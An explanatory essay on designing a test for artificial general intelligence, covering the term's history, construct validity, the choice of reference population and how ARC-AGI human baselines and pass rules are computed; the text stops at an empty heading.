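# How to test for artificial general intelligence: choosing the people, the tasks and the measurement

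## What an AGI test has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that would match human thinking in every area, whereas a chess program matches it only at chess. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek are all trying to build it. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, some prominent computer scientists were already arguing by 2024 that language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) had achieved AGI.

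The phrase "matches human thinking across the board" is too vague to build a test from. Two competent people could each build an honest test from it and reach opposite verdicts on the same machine, because they chose different people to compare the machine with, different tasks and different passing scores.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He worried that automated arms production would set off an arms race nobody could stop. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need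 a human mind, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. Such a system did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look like a statement about minds in general, when the original is closer to a description of the work a system can do.

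The current term has a separate origin. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The book's definition had a different emphasis from Gubrud's, saying that AGIs should be able to learn to solve problems "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". Testing whether a machine can run a mine is different from testing whether it can learn something nobody prepared it for, so the term has been ambiguous almost since it was coined.

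The term "AGI" caught on after IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that researchers adopted it out of frustration with a field that seemed to be settling for single tasks. They wanted to return to the field's earlier, very broad ambitions. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight".

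On Mitchell's account, common definitions of AGI have since dropped physical tasks such as greasing a car and narrowed to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a further narrowing, to the "economically valuable" part of what people do at a computer. The definitions changed because robotics progressed slowly, not because anyone had shown that greasing a car takes no intelligence. A definition's list of tasks may therefore reflect the limits of technology rather than a natural boundary of intelligence.

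### One definition and four words in it

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Big Technology that an AGI must be able to show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all", including the creativity of an Einstein. He offered this as the scientific meaning of the term, as opposed to its use as a marketing slogan. The definition is clear enough as a statement of DeepMind's goal, but anyone writing a test from it would have to decide what "all", "cognitive", "humans" and "can" mean.

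The hardest term to test is "all". No one can list every cognitive capability, so a test can only sample them. A single failure would refute the claim that a system can do everything people can, but no number of successes would prove it. No living person meets the standard either. Nobody is a tax lawyer, a topologist and a poet in Mandarin, if only because life is too short to train for everything.

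An AGI test has to specify what counts as "cognitive". In a test often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Much of the difficulty is in working out where things are and how an unfamiliar coffee maker operates, which a paralysed person could do while giving instructions to someone else. The rest is physical. A definition restricted to work at a computer excludes both parts, while Burnell and colleagues count motor movements among the outputs that a general system should be able to produce.

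"Humans" could mean each human, the typical human, the best human at each task, or humanity as a whole. These readings set very different standards, and the mention of Einstein suggests that Hassabis has one of the more demanding ones in mind.

The word "can" doesn't specify the conditions or how often a system must succeed. Most adults can learn Portuguese if they have two years, and can multiply six-digit numbers if they have paper. Burnell and colleagues point out that an AI system may give wildly different results when it repeats the same task. Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* reported remarks that Hassabis made at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He described systems that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but make mistakes in elementary maths when a question is worded in a certain way. He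 called such systems "jagged" and said that a truly general one should not be like that. Whether a jagged system can do elementary maths depends on the wording of the question, so a test has to specify in advance how many wordings to try and how many errors to allow.

### What a score is evidence of

Psychologists and physicists ran into this kind of problem long before AI researchers did. If you put one hand in cold water and the other in hot, then move both to the same bowl of lukewarm water, it will feel warm to the first hand and cool to the second. With a thermometer, you can instead follow a rule, which is to put the bulb in the water, wait until the column stops moving and read the number. Such a rule is called an operationalisation. It turns a concept into something observable, so that two people applying it reach the same verdict. The property the rule is supposed to measure is called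 the construct, which is temperature in this example and general intelligence in an AGI test.

Agreement between the two people is not enough, because they can agree on a misleading number. If the thermometer contained water, its column would fall as the bowl warmed from 0 to 4 °C, because water shrinks as it warms over that range. Two careful readers would still agree on the reading. This thermometer would lack construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the construct and not something else.

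The American physicist Percy Bridgman would have objected to that wording. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he held that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations by which we measure it. On this view, length measured with a rod and length measured with light signals are strictly two concepts, even where the numbers agree, and we use one word for both for convenience. By the same reasoning, the water column correctly measures water-column temperature, though that quantity may be useless.

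Defining AGI by a test would make the term mean "passes this test", leaving no further question of whether a system that passed is *really* generally intelligent. This is useful for some purposes, such as a bet or contract that depends on the word "AGI", because it gives the parties a verdict without needing a theory of mind. But changing even one task would then change the concept. And if "AGI" means scoring 90% on a particular set of questions, knowing that a system is an AGI gives no reason to expect it to cope with anything outside the set.

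The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl took a different view in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They were concerned with traits that have no single definitive measure. In their view, a test score is evidence about a construct, and researchers justify the construct by testing connected predictions about which other scores should rise with this one, which groups should differ, and what sort of experience should change the result. When a prediction fails, there is a fault in the test or the theory, and researchers have to find out which. The water thermometer fails by this standard because it disagrees with other kinds of thermometer and with the direction in which heat flows.

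On this view, passing a test is evidence that other evidence can outweigh, and much of the argument over AI tests makes sense only if something like this view is true. François Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, to assess flexible reasoning. When OpenAI's o3 model did far better on it than earlier models, José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València told Science News that the puzzles might just assess how well a model recognises images. He offered a different explanation for the score without disputing it, though a strict follower of Bridgman would say the score needed no explanation.

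Researchers also have to establish separately for machines what a test score predicts about other abilities. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, so a short test can help predict abilities well beyond those it measures. Many psychologists attribute this pattern to a common "g factor", and Goertzel counted it as a point in favour of the name AGI. The pattern may not hold for language models. Mitchell writes in Scientific American that a machine's score on the bar exam does not mean that it can go out and do what a human with that score could do.

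Some psychologists doubt that general intelligence exists. Alison Gopnik, of the University of California, Berkeley, says that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that abilities compete. Young children learn quickly and flexibly but, for related reasons, plan poorly for the long term, so no single kind of intelligence is good at everything. Goertzel agrees that no real system will ever be totally general, but maintains that some are more general than others. A test can aim to measure that difference, but generality is then a matter of degree, and people have to choose where to draw the line between AGI and not-AGI.

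Cronbach and Meehl's view seems to suit AGI better than Bridgman's, because hardly anyone cares about the test for its own sake. People want to know whether AGI has arrived because of the effects they expect on jobs, science or safety, and those expectations go well beyond the tasks on the list. Bridgman's strictness is still the right attitude when writing the rule down.

### The decisions, in order

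A complete rule has to settle five things.

1. The reference population, meaning the group of humans whose performance defines "human level".
2. The task battery, meaning the set of tasks that stands in for the whole range of cognitive tasks.
3. The conditions of testing: how much time, how many attempts, what instructions, which tools. For a machine this includes the harness, the software around a model that decides what it sees, remembers and can use.
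4. The aggregation rule, a formula that combines several scores into one, such as an average or a minimum.
5. The pass mark, the score or pattern of scores at which the tester declares the system an AGI.

The order matters because the later choices depend on the earlier ones. For example, a tester can't pick tasks "that humans can do" before deciding which humans. The test conditions are the easiest item to overlook, and they can decide the result. Burnell and colleagues favour testing a whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that the same model then appears more or less intelligent depending on its harness.

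Even careful proposals leave out some of what a test needs. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris published a scale of AGI levels from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", which Morris described as a practical, empirical definition. The scale provides useful vocabulary, but it can't be run as a test because, as Scientific American noted, it does not specify which tasks to use, how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish the human skill levels for comparison.

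### Four demands that are hard to meet together

Filling in all five items would still not guarantee a good test. Most people who argue about AGI want four things from one, usually without saying so:

- Ordinary people count as generally intelligent.
- Systems that everyone agrees are narrow, such as Deep Blue, fail.
- The verdict follows from scores on listed tasks, and not from somebody's impression.
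- The list stands for an open-ended range of tasks, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.

Meeting any one of these requirements is easy. Nearly every adult can pass the coffee test, but it is a single task, and a robot built only for kitchens could pass it too. Letting a panel of judges ask whatever they like, as in Alan Turing's imitation game, comes closer to testing an open-ended range of tasks, but the result then depends on who the judges are.

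A designer might respond by raising the bar. Hassabis has proposed giving a system only the knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* calls this the "Einstein test". Passing would be impressive, but almost every human who has ever lived would fail, including most physicists. The test could be treated as sufficient but not necessary, so that failing it wouldn't show that a person lacks general intelligence. But then failing wouldn't show that a machine lacks it either, and the test could only confirm general intelligence.

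A test can also set the bar too high even if no single task is hard. If a capable adult has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of 50 tasks, and the chances are independent, the probability of a perfect score is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. At 90% per task, it is about 0.5%. Real abilities are correlated to some extent, which would raise these numbers, but requiring success on every task still excludes most of the people the standard was supposed to describe.

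So the designer lowers the bar. Say that ordinary adults, who vary a good deal, score anywhere from 28 to 46 out of 50 (the numbers are invented), and that the pass mark drops to 28 to let them all in. Say also that 35 of the tasks happen to be short written questions. A program that can answer short written questions and is helpless at everything else scores 35 and passes, comfortably ahead of some of the people. A pass mark *t* that satisfies both of the first two demands exists only if

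highest score of any narrow system < *t* ≤ lowest score of any ordinary person,

and here that would need a number above 35 and no higher than 28. Leaving the weakest scorers out of "ordinary" would help, at the price of declaring that those people are not generally intelligent. Nor does the problem need a lopsided battery. If the tasks leak, a program that has stored the answers gets 50 out of 50. Leaks are a practical worry: Science News reported that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to its test data while developing o3, which may account for part of that model's score.

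A test can also separate people from narrow systems by using tasks that people find easy and machines find hard. Moravec's paradox, an observation from 1988, is that what is hard for people is often easy for machines, and vice versa. Computers do complex mathematics, for example, while most robots struggle to fold laundry or turn a doorknob. If the battery consists of tasks like folding laundry and turning doorknobs, people score high and narrow systems score low, so it is easy to set a pass mark between them. But the battery then represents only what machines did badly the year it was written, rather than an open-ended range of tasks, and a builder who trains a system on exactly those tasks can close the gap without making anything general.

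## Choosing the population: everyone, the typical adult or experts

To list the tasks that humans can do, a tester has to decide whether a task counts only if every human can do it, if most can, or if at least one can.

### Three readings of "what humans can do"

Suppose that the reference population is only three people, and that each of them has tried the same five tasks.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
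|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Person 2 | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Person 3 | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass |

If a task counts only when every person can do it, an AGI only has to do task A. All three people meet this standard, but so does a machine built for A alone. If a task counts when at least one person can do it, an AGI has to do all five tasks. Nobody meets this standard, since each person passes only three. If a task counts when most people can do it, an AGI has to do A, B and C. Only person 1 meets this standard, even though it seems to describe the typical member of the group. Person 2 fails C and person 3 fails B.

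The "most" reading can even exclude everyone. Suppose there is also a task F that persons 2 and 3 pass and person 1 fails. It joins the list because two of the three people can do it, but then nobody passes all of A, B, C and F. This happens because the people who make up the majority change from task to task.

Including more kinds of people can make the test easier on one reading and harder on the other, so enlarging the population doesn't settle the matter. The "every" list contains only the tasks that everyone in the population can do, so adding a person can only shorten it or leave it unchanged. The "at least one" list can only grow or stay the same, because it includes any task that someone in the population can do.

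Well-known definitions of AGI differ on this. Hassabis's definition fits "at least one". Shane Legg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he would call a machine an AGI if it could do the kinds of thinking people typically can, and perhaps more, which is closer to "most". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that in a later interview he named both readings. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while "full AGI" covers the entire range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He expected full AGI to arrive three to six years after minimal AGI.

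### Everyone, ordinary adults and educated adults

The most inclusive population is all living humans, including newborns and people who never went to school. The argument for choosing it is that no one's abilities are treated as irrelevant to what "human level" means. But if the test includes only tasks that every person can do, almost no tasks remain, because a newborn can do hardly anything a test could ask for. If none remain, even a pocket calculator would pass the test.

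Taking the median of all humans avoids that result but sets a low standard for most skills, because most people never learn them. A commenter on *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of chess, saying that most people don't know the rules. If that is right, the median human can't play at all, and a program that picks legal moves at random does better. The same goes for translating Portuguese or reading an X-ray. A system with a little ability in everything would beat the median on such tasks without being good at any of them. Written questions are also a poor test for people who can't read, because a low score then reflects a lack of schooling and is little evidence of how well the person reasons.

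A representative sample of adults probably comes closest to what the public means by "human level", and a survey firm can recruit one. By definition, half of the adults will fall below the median on any given task, though not the same half each time. The chess problem remains, since many adults don't play either. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd argues that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting, because employers hire specialists instead. He grants that language models can do things most people can't, such as winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.

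Ordinary adults are still a demanding standard for some tasks. In early 2026, Todd listed tasks that AI systems then did worse than almost all humans. They couldn't manage a project that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They often failed at simple web navigation, and they coped badly with people trying to scam them. Replacing ordinary adults with skilled ones would barely raise the standard on tasks like these, because nearly every adult is already skilled at them. The choice of population matters most for tasks on which people differ widely.

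The commenter who raised chess also proposed a fix: compare the machine with the median human after one month of training in each task. The post's author accepted a version with "appropriate training" in place of the month, and would give the machine the same training if it needed it. The standard then becomes what people can learn rather than what they already know, which fits Goertzel's idea of an AGI as something that can learn to solve unforeseen problems. But the test would take a huge amount of work. With 50 tasks and 100 people per task, a month of training each comes to 5,000 months, or more than 400 years of human effort, for the training alone. A fixed month also wouldn't suit every task, since it is more than enough time to learn the rules of chess but far too little to learn Mandarin.

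It is cheaper to recruit people who are already educated. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard. Burnell and colleagues recruit only adults who have completed upper secondary education or its equivalent, reasoning that real situations call for knowledge that people usually develop through formal education. This excludes adults who had no access to school, however intelligent they are. It also raises the standard more for some tasks than for others. An educated sample will do better at algebra and essays, so a system will need more than a little knowledge to pass those tasks, but the sample will probably do no better at finding the coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

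### Levels of AGI and the skilled adult

In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compare machines with skilled adults. They rate a system on two dimensions. Performance is how well it does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The two dimensions form a grid, and the examples below come from the paper.

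| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None yet |
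| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso". The examples are placed approximately. The language models in the right-hand column date from 2023, but the September 2025 revision still lists no general system above Level 1.

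Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, they judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made them Emerging AGI overall. They didn't specify what share of tasks counts as "most", but they expected it to be very high. It would probably be less than 100%, because individual people are generally intelligent even though their abilities are uneven too.

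The scheme has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. The distinction matters because Deep Blue ranks above 99% of skilled adults at chess, and only its classification as narrow stops it from counting as an AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed five levels of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents their proposal as a criticism of treating generality as binary.

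Above Level 1, Morris and colleagues base their percentiles only on adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's English writing with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This works well for chess, since it excludes people who don't know the rules. But the reference population then changes with every task, from nearly everyone for small talk to a small community of mathematicians for algebraic topology.

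"Competent AGI" is therefore much more demanding than it sounds. If the battery includes enough specialisms, the system has to match the median topologist, the median tax lawyer and the median poet in Mandarin. Each of these people belongs to the sample for only one task, and no human has ever met the standard on all of them. The requirement is close to the "at least one" reading, with median performance required on each task.

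It is also unclear how much skill a person needs to count as skilled. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 400 know the rules of chess, and 50 of those 400 play for a club. Both groups "possess the relevant skill" in some ordinary sense. A chess program beats everyone outside the club and 10 of the 50 club players. That puts it at the 90th percentile of people who know the rules (360 of 400), which makes it Expert, but at the 20th percentile of club players, which is below Competent.

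Morris and colleagues seem to break their own rule when they estimate that DALL-E 2 is Expert because its images are of higher quality than most people can draw. That rule requires a comparison with people who have the skill of drawing, and most people don't have it.

Level 1 avoids this problem by using unskilled humans for the comparison, but that makes the standard much lower. An unskilled human scores zero in topology, and almost any program that produces an answer can equal that.

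### How DeepMind's comparison changed

DeepMind researchers have since moved away from using skilled adults as the only standard. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, offer two human baselines. One is the aggregate performance of a representative sample of adults, for which data may be easier to get. The other is a sample of experts, which suits questions about safety or economic effects. For example, one would compare a model with expert programmers to judge its potential for cyberattacks. Morris and colleagues use aggregates because "no single person is equally good at everything". They also describe a level of AGI as a floor of general capability with peaks of higher ability above it.

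Their worked example shows how easily the populations get mixed. It uses z-scores, which give the distance between a model's score and the human average, measured in standard deviations of the human scores:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, so z = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, the original version of Chollet's grid puzzles, it scored 41% against an average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points, so z = −1.02. The model looks strong in mathematics and weak in visual reasoning, but the AIME average comes from school students who qualified for an invitational contest. The jaggedness paper treats these students as experts, while it describes the ARC-AGI-1 figure only as a human average. If ordinary adults sat the AIME,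 most would probably score close to zero, and the model's lead would be far larger. The example is meant only to illustrate the method, but anyone reading such a profile would need to know which people the model is compared with on each test.

Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, went further and used one sample of adults for every task. A sample of a few thousand adults would contain hardly any topologists or tax lawyers, so the standard for specialist work is lower. But a single sample suits tests of faculties such as memory and attention, which nearly everyone has, better than it would suit tasks drawn from particular professions. In their scheme, a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty can match almost anyone in the sample. They add that such a result would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability.

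### Leading experts

The most demanding option is to compare machines with the best people in each field. Todd quotes a milestone from the forecasting group AI Futures for a system "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The original baseline for ARC-AGI-3, a later ARC test, was less demanding. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as the second-best human.

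If a machine matched the leading expert in every field, hardly anyone would dispute that it was general. The standard is also relevant to whether people could still check or oppose what a machine does, since the best available humans would presumably be the ones trying. But no human meets it, because even experts are outstanding in only one or two fields. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, quotes a similar point from a *Nature* paper: "We don't expect a physicist to match Einstein's insights". If the test covers only a few tasks, even narrow systems can meet the standard, since AlphaFold already outperforms the top scientists at its one task.

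Burnell and colleagues mention matching the best person in the sample as a somewhat stronger test than matching the 99th percentile. But testing one more person can always raise the best score, and they point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

In the three-person example, nobody can do all five tasks, but the three people together can, so a test built on the "at least one" reading describes a team better than a person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another DeepMind paper with Legg among its authors, describes superintelligence as more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans. In the 2023 scheme, a superintelligence had only to beat every individual. The new standard uses a comparison that exists in the real world, but it is harder to meet, because an organisation can do things that none of its members could do alone,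 such as running an airline.

### Does a definition of AGI have to include most people?

The LessWrong post argues against using the more demanding populations. People are the standard examples of general intelligence, but a definition that requires everything any human can do excludes almost all of them, and perhaps all, since no one has world-class abilities in every field. The post concludes that such a definition doesn't define general intelligence.

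The author thinks people overlook this because "anything a human can do on a computer" sounds like ordinary ability. Some human does each of those things brilliantly, so a system that met the requirement would have to be a genius at all of them. People then present AGI as a human-level milestone and call it distant because machines fall short of a standard that almost no human meets. The author thinks at least the average human should meet any definition of AGI, and would use "superintelligence" for systems that match the best humans.

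The argument works against anyone who claims to say what general intelligence *is*, and it may also apply to the post's own proposals. The post defines "strong AGI" as a system that can do everything the average person can do on a computer. If "the average person" means a composite of what most people can do, the three-person example applies again, and most people may fail to match the composite. To be sure of including most people, the author would have to compare each individual's results across all the tasks with the pass mark, not just check whether a majority can do each task.

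One commenter reversed the title's claim, saying that a definition is bad if it *includes* most humans. The commenter argued that everything interesting humanity does depends on abilities most humans lack, and that anyone who has read years of warnings about AGI will expect the word to mean something with those abilities. The author replied that the warnings are mostly about superintelligence.

Todd's essay supports a different reply, that AGI is a useful threshold and need not define intelligence. He argues that an AI with a narrower range than humans remains a tool that makes people more productive, whereas one that could do almost everything people do could act as an independent agent. That would be more like adding workers to the economy, and it might bring explosive growth or human disempowerment. If the threshold is meant to mark where that starts, most people can fall below it without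 this implying that they lack intelligence.

This seems right but incomplete, because a threshold also has to be justified by what happens when a system crosses it. The jaggedness paper suggests that systems with very strong abilities in certain areas could transform society long before they reached a minimum level of ability across all areas. Todd also lists narrower milestones, such as automating AI research, that could matter before any AI can do most other jobs. In that case, the skilled-adult threshold would come too late to warn of some of the effects people care about.

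Defenders of the threshold also can't conclude that a machine below it lacks general intelligence, because the same reasoning would apply to nearly every human.

### Whose abilities count

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that such choices depend on what people value, so technical considerations alone can't settle them. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Calling behaviour intelligent partly means saying it is good, so whoever writes a test has to decide what counts as good.

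People have long argued about intelligence tests for humans. Critics have called the tests racist, pointing to teachers' expectations and to stereotype threat (when fear of confirming a stereotype about one's group affects performance), which affect some groups more than others. Disability advocates object that standardised tests ignore how disabled people perform in a broader social setting. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on this dispute and see a similar problem in the assumption that a general intelligence must be good at everything, when human abilities are so diverse.

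Morris and colleagues offered Levels of AGI as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who use it as one of their main examples, doubt that one standard would be best for all of these purposes. They also complain that defenders of shared standards call them useful without saying for whom. The choice of population supports their criticism, because someone worried about cyberattacks needs to compare the machine with skilled attackers, whereas someone deciding whether it could take over a clerk's job needs to compare it with clerks. The jaggedness paper's use of two baselines is close to an admission that different purposes need different comparisons.

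Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, also starts from human diversity but concludes that "human" isn't a fixed reference point, because people vary so much in culture, education and access to tools. He dismisses "human-level intelligence" as a sociological comparison that can't define anything. He would instead state the tasks, how often each one comes up, the scoring and the resources allowed. That would make claims about AGI more precise, but someone would still have to choose the tasks and the passing score, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could ask the same question about those choices.

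A value judgement can have good reasons behind it. Once the clerk's employer has said what the test is for, a sample of clerks is plainly better than a sample of topologists. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard such judgements as flaws, but they want test designers to state them openly and to involve people outside the industry, especially those more likely to suffer from AI's effects. A wider group might well fail to agree on one population. That would be awkward for a contract that needs a single verdict, but less so for a report that can give several.

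Most adults can see, so a test battery built on the "most" reading will probably include visual puzzles, which a blind lawyer would fail. The tester could excuse her from them, but a text-only program given the same exemption would avoid much of what the test was meant to check. It seems right to excuse the lawyer and not the program, because people already regard her as generally intelligent for reasons other than her score.

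## Turning the people tested into a human baseline

To compare a machine with people, a tester has to test some people and turn their results into a figure called the human baseline. That figure can depend heavily on the method. On ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzle series, the human score is 100%, about 48% or 42%, depending on what one counts.

### ARC-AGI-1: one person, ten people or the average

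Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has a few examples of a coloured grid before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One of the listed human scores, 98%, comes from a single person. That would show that a person can solve nearly all of the puzzles, but not how many others could.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Most received five random puzzles, either from the 400 in the training set or from the 400 harder ones in the public evaluation set. They had three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt only whether it was right.

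| | Training set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average score with two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average score with three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles that at least one person solved | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The 98.8% measures something different from the 98%, so it doesn't confirm that figure. About ten people tried each puzzle, and it counted as solved if any of them succeeded. This is a human panel score, the share of tasks that at least a set number of the people tested solved. Such a score need not be any one person's, and this one can't be, because nobody tried more than ten of the 800 puzzles. Among people who worked on the evaluation set, 33.8% solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none.

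LeGris and colleagues say the averages measure performance and the panel score measures competence, meaning what people can do in principle. The panel score is strong evidence that people can solve the puzzles, and a bigger panel could only raise it. But because it counts a puzzle as solved if at least one person solves it, the score describes a team better than it describes an individual.

The averages are also uncertain because 242 of the 946 people in the evaluation group left before finishing. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the average would be 55.9% if these people had failed all the puzzles they skipped, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic.

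The jaggedness paper calculated Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score using a standard deviation from these data, which LeGris and colleagues had computed across puzzles rather than across people. That standard deviation measures how much the puzzles differ in difficulty, so the z-score doesn't show where the model would rank among people.

### ARC-AGI-2: a panel score of 100%

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, with harder puzzles of the same kind. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every puzzle was solvable. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, each task was solved by at least two people within two attempts, while the average person scored 60%. The panel score of 100% mostly reflects how ARC Prize chose the tasks, since it wanted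 only tasks that people had solved.

An average also depends on which tasks it covers. On ARC-AGI-1, crowd workers scored 12 points lower on the evaluation set than on the training set, and an earlier estimate of 83.8% was based on only 40 training puzzles. Comparing the 60% with a model's score is fair only if both come from the same tasks or from sets of equal difficulty.

Estimates of how long the puzzles take people differ even more. ARC Prize estimates about 30 seconds for a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2. The workers in the study by LeGris and colleagues took more than four minutes per attempt on ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. They probably spent much of that time drawing the answer, because the researchers estimated that thinking took only about a minute on the puzzles people got right.

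### Who played ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each environment has several levels. ARC Prize published 25 environments and kept the other 110 private.

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They had varied jobs and levels of education, and ARC Prize didn't select them for skill at puzzles or tell them the test was connected with AI. Each received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every environment they solved. They got through about nine environments on average, with one attempt at each. They could restart the current level but not return to earlier ones. After 20 minutes on an environment, the testers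 asked them to wrap up, and after 30 they had to stop.

This is a much better sample than one person, but it leaves out anyone who couldn't spend an hour and a half at a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize describes those who tried each environment as "a small uncontrolled panel of around ten members of the general public".

Two of ARC Prize's rules probably raised the success rate. It excluded sessions in which people rushed through the environments with little effort, and it counted a play as an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 actions. The pay may have lowered it, because someone stuck on a hard environment could earn more by giving up and trying an easier one. Half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within six minutes, long before time ran out, so some of those people might have succeeded if they had persisted.

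### What "100% solvable" means

An environment could enter the benchmark only if at least two people independently solved all of its levels. ARC Prize dropped or revised the rest. It tested 414 candidate environments and kept 135, though some candidates may have been revised versions of others.

ARC Prize's main claim is that ARC-AGI-3 is "100% solvable by humans". Its table for the 25 public environments lists 342 plays, and the player solved every level in 145 of them (42%). Without the environment lp85, which accounts for 54 of the plays, the rate is 45%. Success rates ranged from 2 out of 14 people in bp35 to 10 out of 10 in r11l. More people succeeded than failed in only six of the 25 environments. If humans can do a task only when most people can do it, the other 19 don't qualify. The private environments, which determine the official scores, are harder for people too, so their success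 rates are probably lower.

Both figures can be right, because the two-solver rule is easy to satisfy. If one person in five can solve an environment, the probability that at least two of ten testers will solve it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.62,

so the environment has a 62% chance of passing. If it fails and ten new people try it with no change in its difficulty, its overall chance of passing rises to 86%. Even an environment that only one person in ten can solve has a 26% chance with the first ten testers.

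The rule also gets easier to pass as more people play. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports exactly ten testers per environment, but the published table lists between 10 and 54 plays. With 54 testers, an environment that one person in twenty can solve would pass 76% of the time. The environment with 54 plays was not such a case, since 15 people solved it.

Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) built the grid puzzles in another benchmark, *ARCANA*, around analogies with real objects and physical laws. They kept one puzzle, based on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, that only one of six undergraduates solved. In ARC-AGI-3, two of the 12 people who played the environment sp80 solved it. Both success rates are one in six, but only sp80 meets a two-solver rule. A rule that required a minimum share of solvers would treat the puzzle and the environment alike.

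The two-solver rule is reasonable for ruling out tasks that are broken or impossible. It doesn't show that a typical person can do them.

### From action counts to a score

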